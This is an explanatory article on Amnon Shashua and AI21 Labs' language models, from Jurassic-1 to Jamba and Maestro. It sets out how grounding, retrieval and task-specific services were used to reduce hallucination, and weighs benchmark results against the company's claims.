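# Amnon Shashua, AI21 Labs and reliable language models

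## The founding of AI21 Labs and the Jurassic models, 2017 to early 2023

Amnon Shashua is an Israeli computer scientist and entrepreneur. In 1999 he founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. He still runs the company and is a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him an international member in 2026, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua*.

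In 2017 Shashua started AI21 Labs, a company that builds language models, with Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen. AI21 Labs' *We are AI21* lists Shashua as chairman and the other two as co-chief executives. Shoham is an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford and a former principal scientist at Google, known for work on game theory and on systems of many interacting agents. Goshen had co-founded CrowdX, a network analytics company. CTech's *The future of generative AI will be in its precision* also names Shashua among the investors in a $64 million funding round in July 2022, which valued the company at $664 million. He stayed chairman until he announced his departure in July 2026. Because the co-chief executives ran the company, AI21's statements and research papers are not necessarily Shashua's, and only some of the papers carry his name.

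### Five terms

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "You can return this item within", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, adds one of them, and repeats this until it has written an answer. If the shop allows 14 days but the model has never seen its policy, the model may still write "30 days" because that phrase is common in shops' policies. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

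Grounding means making the model answer from supplied documents instead of only from what it learned in training. Here the shop would paste its returns policy in front of the customer's question, so the model can copy the figure 14 from it. The policy has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are mostly words or fragments of words. The first Jurassic model had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 12,600 characters of English, which is enough for a returns policy but far too little for a staff handbook. A task-specific model is a model or service for one job, such as answering customers' questions from the shop's documents, whereas a general chatbot handles many kinds of request.

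### The "Broad AI" forecast

Shashua made his best-known early remark about language models in an interview for "The Next Wave", a web series hosted by the Samsung executive Young Sohn. He contrasted "Narrow AI", which plays chess or perceives the road, with the more general AI he expected language research to make possible soon. According to Mobileye's published account, he said that if progress continued, "within this decade we will have Broad AI", and added that he would not have said so two or three years earlier.

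His reason was the way language models learn. The vision systems he had built his career on needed people to label what was in each picture. A language model needs no labels, because it learns by guessing the next word in a text and comparing its guess with the actual word. Shashua called this training "completely self-supervised" and concluded that developers could build "monster networks" and feed them practically unlimited data.

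Mobileye's account of the interview has no date, but two other pages help to date it. Harman's *Driving into the Future from Autonomous to AI*, the programme's own page, mentions the Dan David Prize that Shashua received in 2020 and a self-driving platform still "to be launched in 2021". VentureBeat's *Driving into the future from autonomous to AI*, a Samsung-sponsored article, describes Pat Gelsinger as chief executive of VMware, a post he left for Intel in February 2021. The interview therefore almost certainly dates from 2020, or the first weeks of 2021 at the latest. That is before AI21 had released any large model and about two years before ChatGPT.

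Shashua offered no test for Broad AI, so the forecast is imprecise. If it means a single system that can handle many kinds of problem, general-purpose language models met it well before 2030. The forecast did not cover how often such a system would be right, though he discussed error in self-driving cars in the same interview. He said that people tolerate occasional crashes in phones and computers, which are sophisticated, but not in aircraft, which are less so. A self-driving car has to be both sophisticated and accurate, and there, he said, "the tolerance for failure is almost zero". He credited the distinction to Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, who co-wrote two AI21 papers with him in 2022.

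Intel's *CES 2021 Thomas Friedman Prof Amnon Shashua* (2021) dates a second conversation, with the columnist Thomas Friedman at the CES trade show, to 13 January 2021. The summary in Mobileye's *CEO Amnon Shashua on the Technological Megashifts Impacting Our World* lists "the imminent arrival of 'General AI'" among the topics, though the wording is the company's, not Shashua's. Mobileye does quote a question he recalled from its work on formal rules for safe driving: "How do you go ahead and translate 'be careful' into code?"

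### Jurassic-1

AI21 released its first large models, Jurassic-1, in August 2021, along with AI21 Studio, a service that let outside developers use them. *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* described the company's mission as making machines "thought partners" in reading and writing, and called the larger model the largest any company had made generally available to developers. Customers could also train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples of their own task.

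*Jurassic-1*, by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021), gives the technical account. Its four authors include Shoham but not Shashua. The obvious comparison was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before and which had nearly the same number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 178 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
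| Width of each layer | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Vocabulary | 50,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| Average accuracy on ten tasks, without examples | 66.7% | 66.7% |

AI21 made two design choices of its own for Jurassic-1, one of which was the number of layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and for a fixed number of parameters the designer can use many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. A theory that Yoav Levine, Shashua and others published in 2020 predicted that a model of this size would work best with about 80 layers, so Shashua's research shaped Jurassic-1 even though he did not co-write the paper about it. AI21 used 76 to suit its hardware. Wide layers also let a chip do more work in parallel, and this design generated text up to 23% faster than GPT-3's on the same machines.

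The other choice was a larger vocabulary. Most models of the time had vocabularies of at most 50,000 tokens, none longer than a word. Jurassic-1 had about five times as many, including whole phrases such as "bank accounts" and "Higgs boson". It needed 28% fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same English text, which made it cheaper to run and let it fit 39% more text in a window of the same length. Users could therefore show it more worked examples, and the smaller Jurassic-1 model classified texts more accurately with examples that GPT-3 had no room for.

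Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 were about equal in quality. Lieber and colleagues first measured how well each model predicted text from 19 collections, a measure closely related to perplexity, and Jurassic-1 did better on all but three. The models' average scores were identical on the ten tasks, which were mostly multiple-choice or yes/no questions. In *New GPT-3 competitor* (2021), Quintin Pope found it interesting that Jurassic-1 was not much larger than GPT-3, since earlier trends had suggested a successor at least ten times GPT-3's size.

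None of these tests counted false statements in text the model wrote freely, but one result bears on reliability. On a set of difficult school science questions, Jurassic-1's accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 49.7% depending on whether the prompt used "Q:" or "question:" and on how many line breaks followed. That difference is as large as the gap between Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 on the same test.

Lieber and colleagues reported that their model tended to pair "doctor" with "he" and "nurse" with "she". It was marginally less biased than GPT-3 on one benchmark, but they warned against reading much into that. They advised customers to write prompts carefully and filter suspect output. The company, however, declined to tell VentureBeat, for its article *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, what it had done to reduce bias or whether outsiders could audit the models before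 launch.

### Building around a frozen model

Developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of that task and changing its parameters. The model then gets worse at other things, and adding another task later can mean retraining it on all of them. In April 2022, AI21 researchers argued in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022) for keeping the large model's parameters unchanged, or "frozen", and training small components around it. Shashua was one of the paper's thirteen authors, along with Shalev-Shwartz and Shoham, but he was not the lead author.

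They tried three kinds of component. One was a small network that read each input and produced a custom prompt for it, made of numbers instead of words. With these prompts, a frozen Jurassic-1 model of 7 billion parameters averaged 61.9 across a large collection of language tasks, against 61.6 for a fine-tuned model of 11 billion, though the frozen model was clearly worse at summarising. Another component sorted passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia, so that those most likely to contain the answer would fit into the context window. Using these passages, a frozen model of 17 billion parameters matched a leading fine-tuned system.

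The third idea was to run the same model twice on one question. Levine and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with known answers, and gave the model no documents to consult. A single pass through the 7-billion-parameter model got 21.6% of answers exactly right. In the simpler two-pass version, the model wrote 16 candidate answers, then read them along with the question and gave a final answer, which raised the score to 23.4%. In the stronger version, a small trained network called the connector fed the model's internal output from the first pass into the second without turning it into words. This version scored 26.0%, 4.4 points above the single pass.

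The connector added up to 400 million trained parameters, which might have improved results even without a second pass. To check this, the researchers attached a connector to a single pass in shorter training runs. The score on their development questions rose from 17.1% to 18.6%, and adding the second pass raised it to 20.8%, so the second pass accounted for most of the gain. Even the best version still missed about three questions in four, and the method gave users no way to tell which answers to trust.

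The economic argument has held up better than the scores. Levine and colleagues argued that a company could pay for extra passes only on hard questions, instead of training a larger model and using it for everything. Reasoning models, which use more computation before answering, have since made a version of this approach routine.

### Sending sums to a calculator

A month later, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) proposed a broader design in *MRKL Systems* (short for "Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language" and pronounced "miracle"). They started from the failings of language models, including their own. A model had no access to the current exchange rate or a company's private database. It could add two-digit numbers but would "confidently spit out nonsensical answers" when given four-digit ones. They wrote that larger models would improve but never become as dependable as a 1970s pocket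 calculator. Shashua is again a co-author, one of seventeen, but the list is mostly alphabetical, so readers can infer little from it about who did what.

Their remedy was a router, a small neural network that reads each request and passes it to the part of the system best suited to it. That might be a calculator, a currency converter, a database or, when nothing else fits, the general language model. AI21 built such a system, called Jurassic-X, and let a few partners try it. An answer from the calculator also comes with a reason a user can check, unlike the language model's own answers.

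In the arithmetic experiment, the router had to extract the numbers and the operation from ordinary language before the calculator could add anything. Karpas and colleagues trained it on sums with single-digit numbers and tested it on sums with up to nine digits. It got every addition right, while GPT-3, without a calculator, fell from 100% on two-digit sums to 80.4% on three digits, 25.5% on four and 9.3% on five. The test was undemanding, with about 50 problems for each length and a single phrasing, "How much is x plus y?".

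Changes in wording were harder for the router. A router trained only on digits scored 15.6% when the numbers were spelled out as words, and one trained only on single operations scored 1% on questions such as "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?". Since the calculator does not make mistakes, all these errors came from misinterpreting the question. Training the router on spelled-out numbers instead of digits raised accuracy to nearly 99% on both forms, and the researchers concluded that each hand-over to a tool needs its own careful training and testing. They also claimed that neural networks cannot do some kinds of reasoning at all. Later models have made that claim outdated, while calling outside tools has become standard practice.

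### Jurassic-2

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Shoham told CTech that language models tend to give confident answers that are often wrong. Businesses would need something more precise, he said: "If you write an email to a customer you can't get it wrong."

AI21 released Jurassic-2 in March 2023. According to AI21 Labs' *Announcing Jurassic-2 and Task-Specific APIs*, it came in three sizes, ran up to 30% faster than its predecessor and handled six more languages, including Spanish and German. The two larger sizes also had versions that could follow plain instructions without first being shown examples. AI21 ran its own evaluation on HELM, Stanford's broad set of tests for language models, and reported that the largest version won 86.8% of head-to-head comparisons with other models and that only one model then ranked higher.

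AI21 no longer promoted its models on size. It told Tech Monitor that the smallest Jurassic-2 outperformed the largest Jurassic-1. Much of the change was in the training. The company later reported, in Stanford CRFM's transparency report *AI21 Labs*, that Jurassic-2 had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, four times as many as Jurassic-1. The context window also grew fourfold, to 8,192 tokens in the version offered on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

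AI21 Labs released five task-specific services with the models, for paraphrasing, summarising, correcting grammar, improving text and dividing it by topic. It said that many customers were adapting the general model to the same few jobs, and that a ready-made service would save them the trouble. The Gartner analyst Bern Elliot told TechTarget that the appeal of specialised models was not having to work with such massive ones. Neither argument concerned accuracy, but AI21 also published a faithfulness rate for the summarising service, which measures how well a summary agrees with the facts in the original text. It reported a rate 19% above that of OpenAI's Davinci-003. This was the company's own test of its own product, and a summary can be faithful to a source that is wrong. Still, the test came closer to measuring hallucination than anything AI21 had published about Jurassic-1.

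## Hallucination, grounding and task-specific models, 2023

In a Globes interview of 1 September 2023, *Amnon Shashua*, two days after AI21 announced a $155 million funding round, Shashua said the company had managed to "significantly reduce" hallucinations, which other companies had not been able to eliminate completely. One of its methods was to refer the model to outside repositories. He said, for example, that a GPT model would not answer questions about his academic lectures in enough depth, but that its success rate would be higher if it could consult his lecture database.

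He gave no figures for AI21's models before and after the change or for its competitors. The claim was also fairly modest, since he spoke of fewer hallucinations, not none.

In the same interview, Shashua said that data security had guided AI21 from the start. He cited One Zero, a bank that had recently begun working with the company, partly because of its high level of security. Shashua was an early investor in the bank, but insisted that it had chosen AI21 objectively and without his intervention. Security matters for grounding because customers must hand over their documents, and the most useful ones are often confidential.

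Suppose someone asks a language model where Shashua lectured on computer vision in May 2019, and the answer is Haifa. Without retrieval, the model may write "Jerusalem" because Shashua is a professor there. With retrieval, a search program finds the database entry "May 2019, computer vision, Haifa" and puts it before the question, which makes "Haifa" by far the most likely continuation.

The model can still be wrong if the database has no entry for the lecture or the search returns one from May 2018 instead. It may also receive the right entry and write something different.

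### In-Context RALM

Shashua had co-written a paper on a method of this kind with six AI21 colleagues. Earlier retrieval systems had mostly changed the language model's internal design and trained it further, which is expensive, and impossible for customers who can only use a model over the internet. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, left the model unchanged and simply put a retrieved passage in front of its text. They called the method In-Context RALM. It works as follows:

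1. The system takes the last 32 tokens of the text so far as its search query.
2. A search program looks for the best match in a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia cut into passages of 100 words. The program, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query.
3. The system puts the best passage in front of the text.
4. The model predicts the next four tokens.
5. The system searches again with the new last 32 tokens and replaces the passage.

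As a formula, the probability of a whole text is

$$P(w_1,\ldots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_\theta\left(w_t\mid d_t,\,w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1}\right),\qquad d_t=R(w_{m-31},\ldots,w_m),\qquad m=4\left\lfloor\frac{t-1}{4}\right\rfloor$$

The tokens of the text are *w*₁ to *w<sub>n</sub>*, and *d<sub>t</sub>* is the passage placed before the text when the model predicts token *w<sub>t</sub>*. The search, *R*, uses the 32 tokens ending at *m*, the position of the latest search, to find that passage. The half-brackets round down to a whole number, so *m* increases by four at a time. The model's parameters, *θ*, never change. Without the passage, this is the ordinary formula for a language model, which multiplies the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it.

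Ram and colleagues settled on a 32-token query by experiment. A shorter query left out useful context, while a longer one gave too little weight to the newest words. Searching more often improved the predictions but took more time, because the model has to process its text again whenever the passage changes. BM25, which needs little computing power, did better than three search programs based on neural networks.

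The researchers measured the benefit mainly by perplexity. A perplexity of 37.5 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37.5 equally likely words. The main test was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers removed the test articles from the search collection so the system could not look up the text it had to predict.

| Model | No retrieval | With BM25 | With a trained reranker |
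|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 110 million parameters | 37.5 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 20.0 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 9.9 | 8.8 | not tested |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 8.5 | 7.6 | not tested |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 6.3 | 6.1 | not tested |

The reranker is a small extra network that selects from BM25's top 16 passages. BM25 only matches words, so its top result is often not the most useful. Ram and colleagues trained the reranker on 300,000 examples from the same collection to select passages that made the following text easier to predict.

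Retrieval cut perplexity by 21% for the smallest GPT-2 model but by only 3% for the largest LLaMA model. LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, which may partly explain the difference. It cannot be the full explanation, because the training data for Meta's OPT models also included Wikipedia, and with retrieval the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model matched the 66-billion-parameter one.

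The researchers also tested LLaMA on two sets of questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They gave it the two best passages from a neural search program and counted the answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Natural Questions, without passages | With passages | TriviaQA, without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 10.3% | 28.0% | 47.5% | 56.0% |
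| LLaMA, 13 billion | 12.0% | 31.0% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 13.7% | 32.3% | 58.3% | 62.7% |

When given retrieved passages, the smallest of these models got twice as many Natural Questions right as the largest did without them. Retrieval raised the largest model's score by 18.6 percentage points, although it had barely changed that model's perplexity on WikiText-103. The largest model still missed two questions in three. Exact matching counts some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, but the test also gave no credit for an answer of "I don't know", which a business would often prefer to a wrong answer.

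### Better prediction and fewer false statements

Perplexity is a poor measure of factual accuracy because it averages over every token. In the sentence "he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985", most of the tokens aren't part of the date. A model can get better at predicting grammar and style while remaining just as likely to write 1987 instead. A retrieved passage can also lower perplexity by supplying the subject's vocabulary, without making the model more accurate.

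Shashua also co-authored a paper that tried to measure the difference. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) took one sentence from each of 2,994 Wikipedia articles and had another language model write three false versions of it, with as few changes as possible. The model being tested was given the article up to that sentence, and it passed if it assigned the true version a higher average probability per token than any of the false ones. Guessing would score 25%, and the best model tested scored 58%.

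Perplexity and this score usually ranked models in the same order. But GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had a slightly better perplexity than the 66-billion-parameter OPT model (7.4 against 7.6) and picked the true sentence less often (53.5% of the time against 57.7%). To see which measure was more reliable, the researchers had both models continue the articles freely and checked the results by hand. Among the continuations that touched on the fact in question, 38.8% of OPT's were true and 24.8% of GPT-J's.

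Muhlgay and colleagues then added In-Context RALM, and every model they tried it on chose the true sentence more often, though the relative improvement was smaller than the one in perplexity. Published research therefore supported Shashua's claim that outside repositories reduce errors. But both papers tested other organisations' models, so they do not show how far AI21 had reduced hallucination in its own.

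### Contextual Answers

AI21 began selling Contextual Answers, a grounded question-answering service, on 19 July 2023. It became the company's main example of a task-specific model. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Using task-specific models from AI21 Labs on AWS* (2024) lists better refusals as an advantage of such models for customers who want an answer only when the documents support it.

A customer uploads documents such as policies, manuals or financial reports, and the customer's employees or clients ask questions in ordinary language. AI21 Labs' *Introducing Contextual Answers* illustrates this with three company policies. When a user asks "How many days can I work from home?", the service searches for the most relevant passages, and the model answers "Two days a week" and lists its sources. When the user asks about a meal allowance, which none of the policies mentions, the service returns an empty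 response.

Developers could also skip the search and send a text along with the question. According to AI21 Labs' technical documentation, the service then returns the answer and a separate true-or-false value showing whether it found one in the text. A customer's software can act on that value, for instance by passing unanswered questions to a person. A refusal that a general chatbot phrases in its own way is much harder for software to recognise.

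The documentation's example shows a limit of the method. The supplied text says that the US economy grew 7% in 2021 despite the Delta and Omicron variants of the coronavirus. Asked whether the economy shrank after Omicron arrived, the service answers "No" and quotes the 7%. But Omicron emerged only in late November 2021, so growth over the whole year is almost no evidence of what happened afterwards. A user who checked the source would find the 7% there and might accept the answer, even though the figure does not support it.

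AI21 described the product in stronger terms than Shashua did. Its press release, published in AIwire's *AI21 Labs Introduces Contextual Answers, a Plug-and-Play Solution to Enhance Business Efficiency* (2023), said the company had engineered the service to "only return fully accurate, relevant answers". The headline in MarTech Series' *AI21 Labs Brings Generative AI to the Enterprise* called it an engine "that Eliminates Hallucinations", and SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs announces a plug-and-play tool that promises to fix AI hallucinations* (2023) reported the launch in similar terms. AI21 Labs' product page, *Question Answering AI That's Grounded in Your Organization's Knowledge*, makes the weaker claim that the service "minimizes" hallucinations.

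The press release also said that the service had no context windows and could take hundreds of millions of documents. It could do so because the search selected a few passages to give the model. With a collection that large, the quality of the answers depends heavily on the search.

In VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs debuts Contextual Answers, a plug-and-play AI engine for enterprise data*, Tal Delbari, who led the team responsible for the service, said that it would not mix a company's knowledge with what the model had learned from the internet. Customers could restrict it to particular files or folders. They could also run it in their own private cloud on AWS, which partly supports Shashua's remarks on security.

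AI21 later tested Contextual Answers against general models, including GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Claude 3. The test, which AI21 Labs described in *AI21’s Contextual Answers Outperforms Leading Foundation Models on Question Answering Tasks*, used 1,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD 2.0, a public dataset. Half of the questions could not be answered from the passages. AI21 reported that its model was the most accurate overall and the best at recognising unanswerable questions. It judged this recognition by how many of the unanswerable questions each model spotted and how often a model was right when it declined to answer. Both measures are needed because a model could avoid hallucinating by declining every question.

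This evidence is relevant, but it comes from AI21, the seller. The short reference answers suit a model built to be brief. AI21 also had to identify many of the chatbots' refusals by hand, so its judgement affected the scores. The questions came with their passages, so the test did not cover searching for them, which customers with large collections would depend on.

### The August 2023 funding release

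On 30 August, AI21 Labs announced a funding round that valued the company at $1.4 billion. The investors included Google, Nvidia and Shashua himself. The title of the release referred to bringing "reliable AI" to businesses (AI21 Labs, 2023). The co-chief executives, Shoham and Goshen, said that AI21's technology provided the "robustness, predictability and explainability" that businesses required. They credited its language models and its "neurosymbolic technology", which combines neural networks with explicit rules or programs, as the company had done with its calculator in 2022.

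In the release, Shashua said the money would help AI21 reach its goal of "the next-level of AI with the capabilities of reasoning across many domains", and that he expected a global impact "quite soon". He did not mention accuracy or trust there, but the co-chief executives promoted reliability as a feature of the existing product. In Globes two days later, he said that language models had a "glass ceiling", so he evidently did not think current ones had reached the level AI21 was aiming for. He also discussed hallucination when Globes interviewed him.

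### Is hallucination fixable?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that summer that no such product could solve the problem. "This isn't fixable," she told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*). She described a language model as a system for modelling how likely different strings of words are. Shashua and his Mobileye colleague Shalev-Shwartz explained the first stage of training in much the same way in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023).

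Bender concluded that language models only ever make things up, so when their text is correct, "that is by chance". She said developers might tune them to be right more often, but the models would still fail, probably in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more hopeful, predicting in June 2023 that the problem would be much smaller within a year and a half to two years and that people would no longer be talking about it.

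Her second conclusion has held up better than her first, which is too strong. A relevant passage more than doubled a model's score on Natural Questions, which would not happen if correct answers were a matter of chance. A system that predicts words can be right for a systematic reason, such as the answer appearing in its input.

In late 2025, after Altman's two years had passed, Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, gave leading models more than 7,700 articles and told them to summarise each one using only the information in it. Another model judged whether each summary contained anything the article did not support. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, did best, with unsupported content in 3.3% of its summaries. The rate was above 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model. Rates were generally higher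 for long or complex articles.

These figures depend on the judging model, which also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also from Vectara, introduced an improved judge that uses human-labeled examples of hallucinations and covers question answering as well as summaries. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates for a selection of models still ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

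*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) tested 35 models with downloadable weights on documents generated with templates from a database of made-up facts. The correct answer to every question could be determined from the database, so a program marked the responses instead of a judging model. Some questions could be answered from a single document, while others were about people, things or details that the documents did not mention. The table shows results for four of the models with 32,000 tokens of documents.

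| Model | Wrong when a document held the answer | Invented an answer when none did |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 53% |

The good models rarely misread a document, but several of them still invented answers when the documents had none. Even at each model's best settings, the median rate of invention was about 25%, and the lowest was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5. GLM 4.5 had invented nothing at this length in Roig's smaller study two months earlier, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), so a perfect score on a limited test does not mean that a model never hallucinates. That study also supports Bender's point about errors that readers miss, since users cannot tell the inventions from correct answers without checking.

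The models in these tests are now at least about a year old, and the exact rates will have changed. The results still support Shashua's word "reduce" over AI21's "eliminates", at least for grounding in general, since none of the studies tested Contextual Answers itself. They also lend some support to the case for task-specific models. Roig found that a model's family was a better predictor than its size of how often it fabricated information, and concluded that resistance to fabrication comes largely from training. If so, a company could train a modest model to decline questions reliably, as AI21 said it had done.

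Supplying more text made the problem worse for most models. GLM 4.5's rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19% when Roig supplied 128,000 tokens of documents instead of 32,000. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models tested stayed below 10%. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 70% of the unanswerable questions at that length, up from 7% at the shortest. Searching for a few good passages is therefore still useful even when the whole collection would fit in a model's context window.

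## The Jamba models, enterprise customers and Shashua's departure, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 AI21 released Jamba, whose context window of 256,000 tokens was about 30 times the size of Jurassic-2's. It could take in about 190,000 English words at once, by the usual estimate of three words to four tokens. That is enough for several annual reports or a long contract with all its amendments. Shoham co-wrote the technical paper, *Jamba* (2024), but Shashua did not.

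### How Jamba saves memory

Most language models are Transformers, whose layers use a method called attention. An attention layer compares each new token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, the computer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention layer. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text:

$$\text{cache size}=2\times\text{attention layers}\times\text{numbers per key}\times\text{bytes per number}\times\text{tokens}$$

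In each of Jamba's attention layers, a token's key and value each have 1,024 numbers of two bytes, so one layer needs 4,096 bytes per token, or about 1 gigabyte for a full context window. If all 32 of Jamba's layers used attention, the cache for a single user's text would take about 32 gigabytes, but only four do, so it takes about 4 gigabytes.

The other 28 are Mamba layers, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. A Mamba layer keeps no record of individual tokens. It has a block of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token:

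$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the input for token *t*, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the state after that token, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the layer's output. *A<sub>t</sub>* sets how much of the old state is kept, *B<sub>t</sub>* sets how much of the new token is added, and *C<sub>t</sub>* sets which parts of the state go into the output. All three depend on the token, so the layer can retain information about a name while gradually discarding information about a word like "the". The state is the same size after ten tokens as after 200,000.

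A Mamba layer's state has a fixed size, so it has to lose detail. Attention can go back to an exact figure on page 3, while a Mamba layer has only what remains of that figure in its state. AI21's researchers saw a related weakness when they trained small models of each kind. When they prompted the pure Mamba model to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", it often didn't follow the format of the examples and produced something like "Very Good" or "3/10" instead. A model with one attention layer in every eight followed the format, and Jamba uses the same proportion.

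Jamba also uses a technique called mixture-of-experts. Every second layer contains 16 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. As a result, Jamba uses only 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters per token. This saves computation but not memory, because the computer still has to hold all the experts. Even so, the model fits on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

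*Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes two successors that AI21 released in August 2024. Jamba-1.5-Mini is an updated version of the first model, further trained to follow instructions. Jamba-1.5-Large has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active, and can process a full context window on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips. AI21 published the weights of both models, so customers could run them on their own computers. By January 2026 the company had added a reasoning model, which it described as faster and more memory-efficient than competing systems, according to Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*. AI21 stopped developing the Jamba family in May 2026.

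### What a long window adds to grounding

Suppose page 12 of a contract sets a notice period of 60 days and an amendment on page 180 shortens it to 30. A search for "notice period" may find page 12 and miss the amendment, particularly if the amendment refers only to "clause 9.2". A model given these results will then answer "60 days" and cite a real page. If the whole contract fits in the context window, the model at least has both passages. A long window also helps with questions that no single passage can answer, such as which of five suppliers' contracts has the strictest penalty.

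But a model may not use the amendment even when it is in the window. AI21 reported that the Jamba-1.5 models could effectively use all 256,000 tokens, based on RULER, a set of artificial tests from researchers at Nvidia. Typical tasks are finding a string hidden in unrelated text and following a chain of variables. A length counts as effective on RULER if the model scores above 85.6% at that length, so a model can qualify while getting one answer in seven wrong.

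RULER also mainly tests whether a model can find information that is in the text. It does not test whether a model invents answers to unanswerable questions, which Roig found in 2026 that most models did more often as their input grew. Jamba's design allows it to process long inputs with fewer computing resources, but that alone does not stop a model from inventing details such as a penalty clause.

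### The case for enterprise trust

Goshen presented Jamba-1.5-Large at a conference in September 2024 as an answer to businesses' doubts about AI. Citing an Amazon report, he said that only 6% of organisations had generative AI in production, mainly because the technology was "still not reliable enough". His examples, according to Calcalist's *Not just another scaled-up model*, were hallucinations and wrong results in simple multiplication. He also complained that models did not explain their answers, that Transformers were inefficient and that companies were reluctant to upload trade secrets and contracts to cloud services.

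Jamba's design addressed the last two complaints most directly, because a model that needs less memory is cheaper to run on a customer's own servers. Goshen also said Jamba "generates fewer hallucinations", but gave no rate and named no model for comparison.

In March 2025, Shoham described the same Amazon figure differently, saying in Globes' *Yoav Shoham* that companies were testing hundreds of AI projects and launching just 6% of them. A company that tests 100 projects and launches six has generative AI in production, so it would count as a success in Goshen's version but mostly as a failure in Shoham's. In both versions, the figure measures how much businesses used AI. The founders added their own explanation that errors were the main obstacle.

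He supported that explanation by pointing to the harm that rare errors do. In business, he said, if you are brilliant 95% of the time but "talk nonsense 5% of the time, you're dead". A bank that answers 10,000 questions a day with 95% accuracy sends out 500 wrong answers, and its staff do not know which ones they are. Shoham called the usual way of working "Prompt and Pray". He said errors are hard to spot because they are buried in long texts that are otherwise good.

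Asked whether Jamba ever made mistakes, Shoham replied, "We're talking about almost zero errors", and added that AI21 had come across almost nothing bizarre at the organisations using it. If errors are hard to recognise, however, customers may miss many of them, so their experience is weak evidence of how often Jamba is wrong. His example was the customer service system at One Zero, the digital bank that Shashua controls, so it was hardly independent.

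The interviewers told Shoham that Jamba was missing from the top of public rankings such as Hugging Face's. He answered that AI21's business customers paid little attention to such rankings. His answer is partly fair, because general rankings do not measure how well a model answers from a company's documents. But they were the easiest outside evidence for buyers to consult, and Jamba did not do well in them.

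By April 2026 Shoham placed less emphasis on the model itself. He told Calcalist in *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* that language models were "necessary but not sufficient in terms of reliability". He accepted statistical guesses in weather forecasting, where nobody can know the answer in advance, but not in a summary of a financial report. He expected trust to come from systems that pass work to proven tools, such as calculators, and verify the results. AI21's researchers had proposed a similar system, with a router and a calculator, in 2022.

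### Maestro

AI21 launched Maestro in March 2025 to build such systems. Maestro plans a task, makes several calls to language models and other tools, and checks the results. It also works with competitors' models, including GPT and Claude. Shoham told Globes that this was the future of the industry, because "the various models will always have some degree of inaccuracy".

One customer, the French retailer Fnac, first came to AI21 to automate its product descriptions. A description might, for example, have to be in French, stay under 100 words, state the voltage and make no claim that isn't in the manufacturer's data sheet. With a single prompt, the model has to meet all four conditions in one attempt. A system that plans and checks can fetch the data sheet, write several drafts, test each against the conditions and rewrite those that fail. An ordinary program can count the words without error,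 but deciding whether the data sheet supports a claim usually takes another language model, which can also make mistakes.

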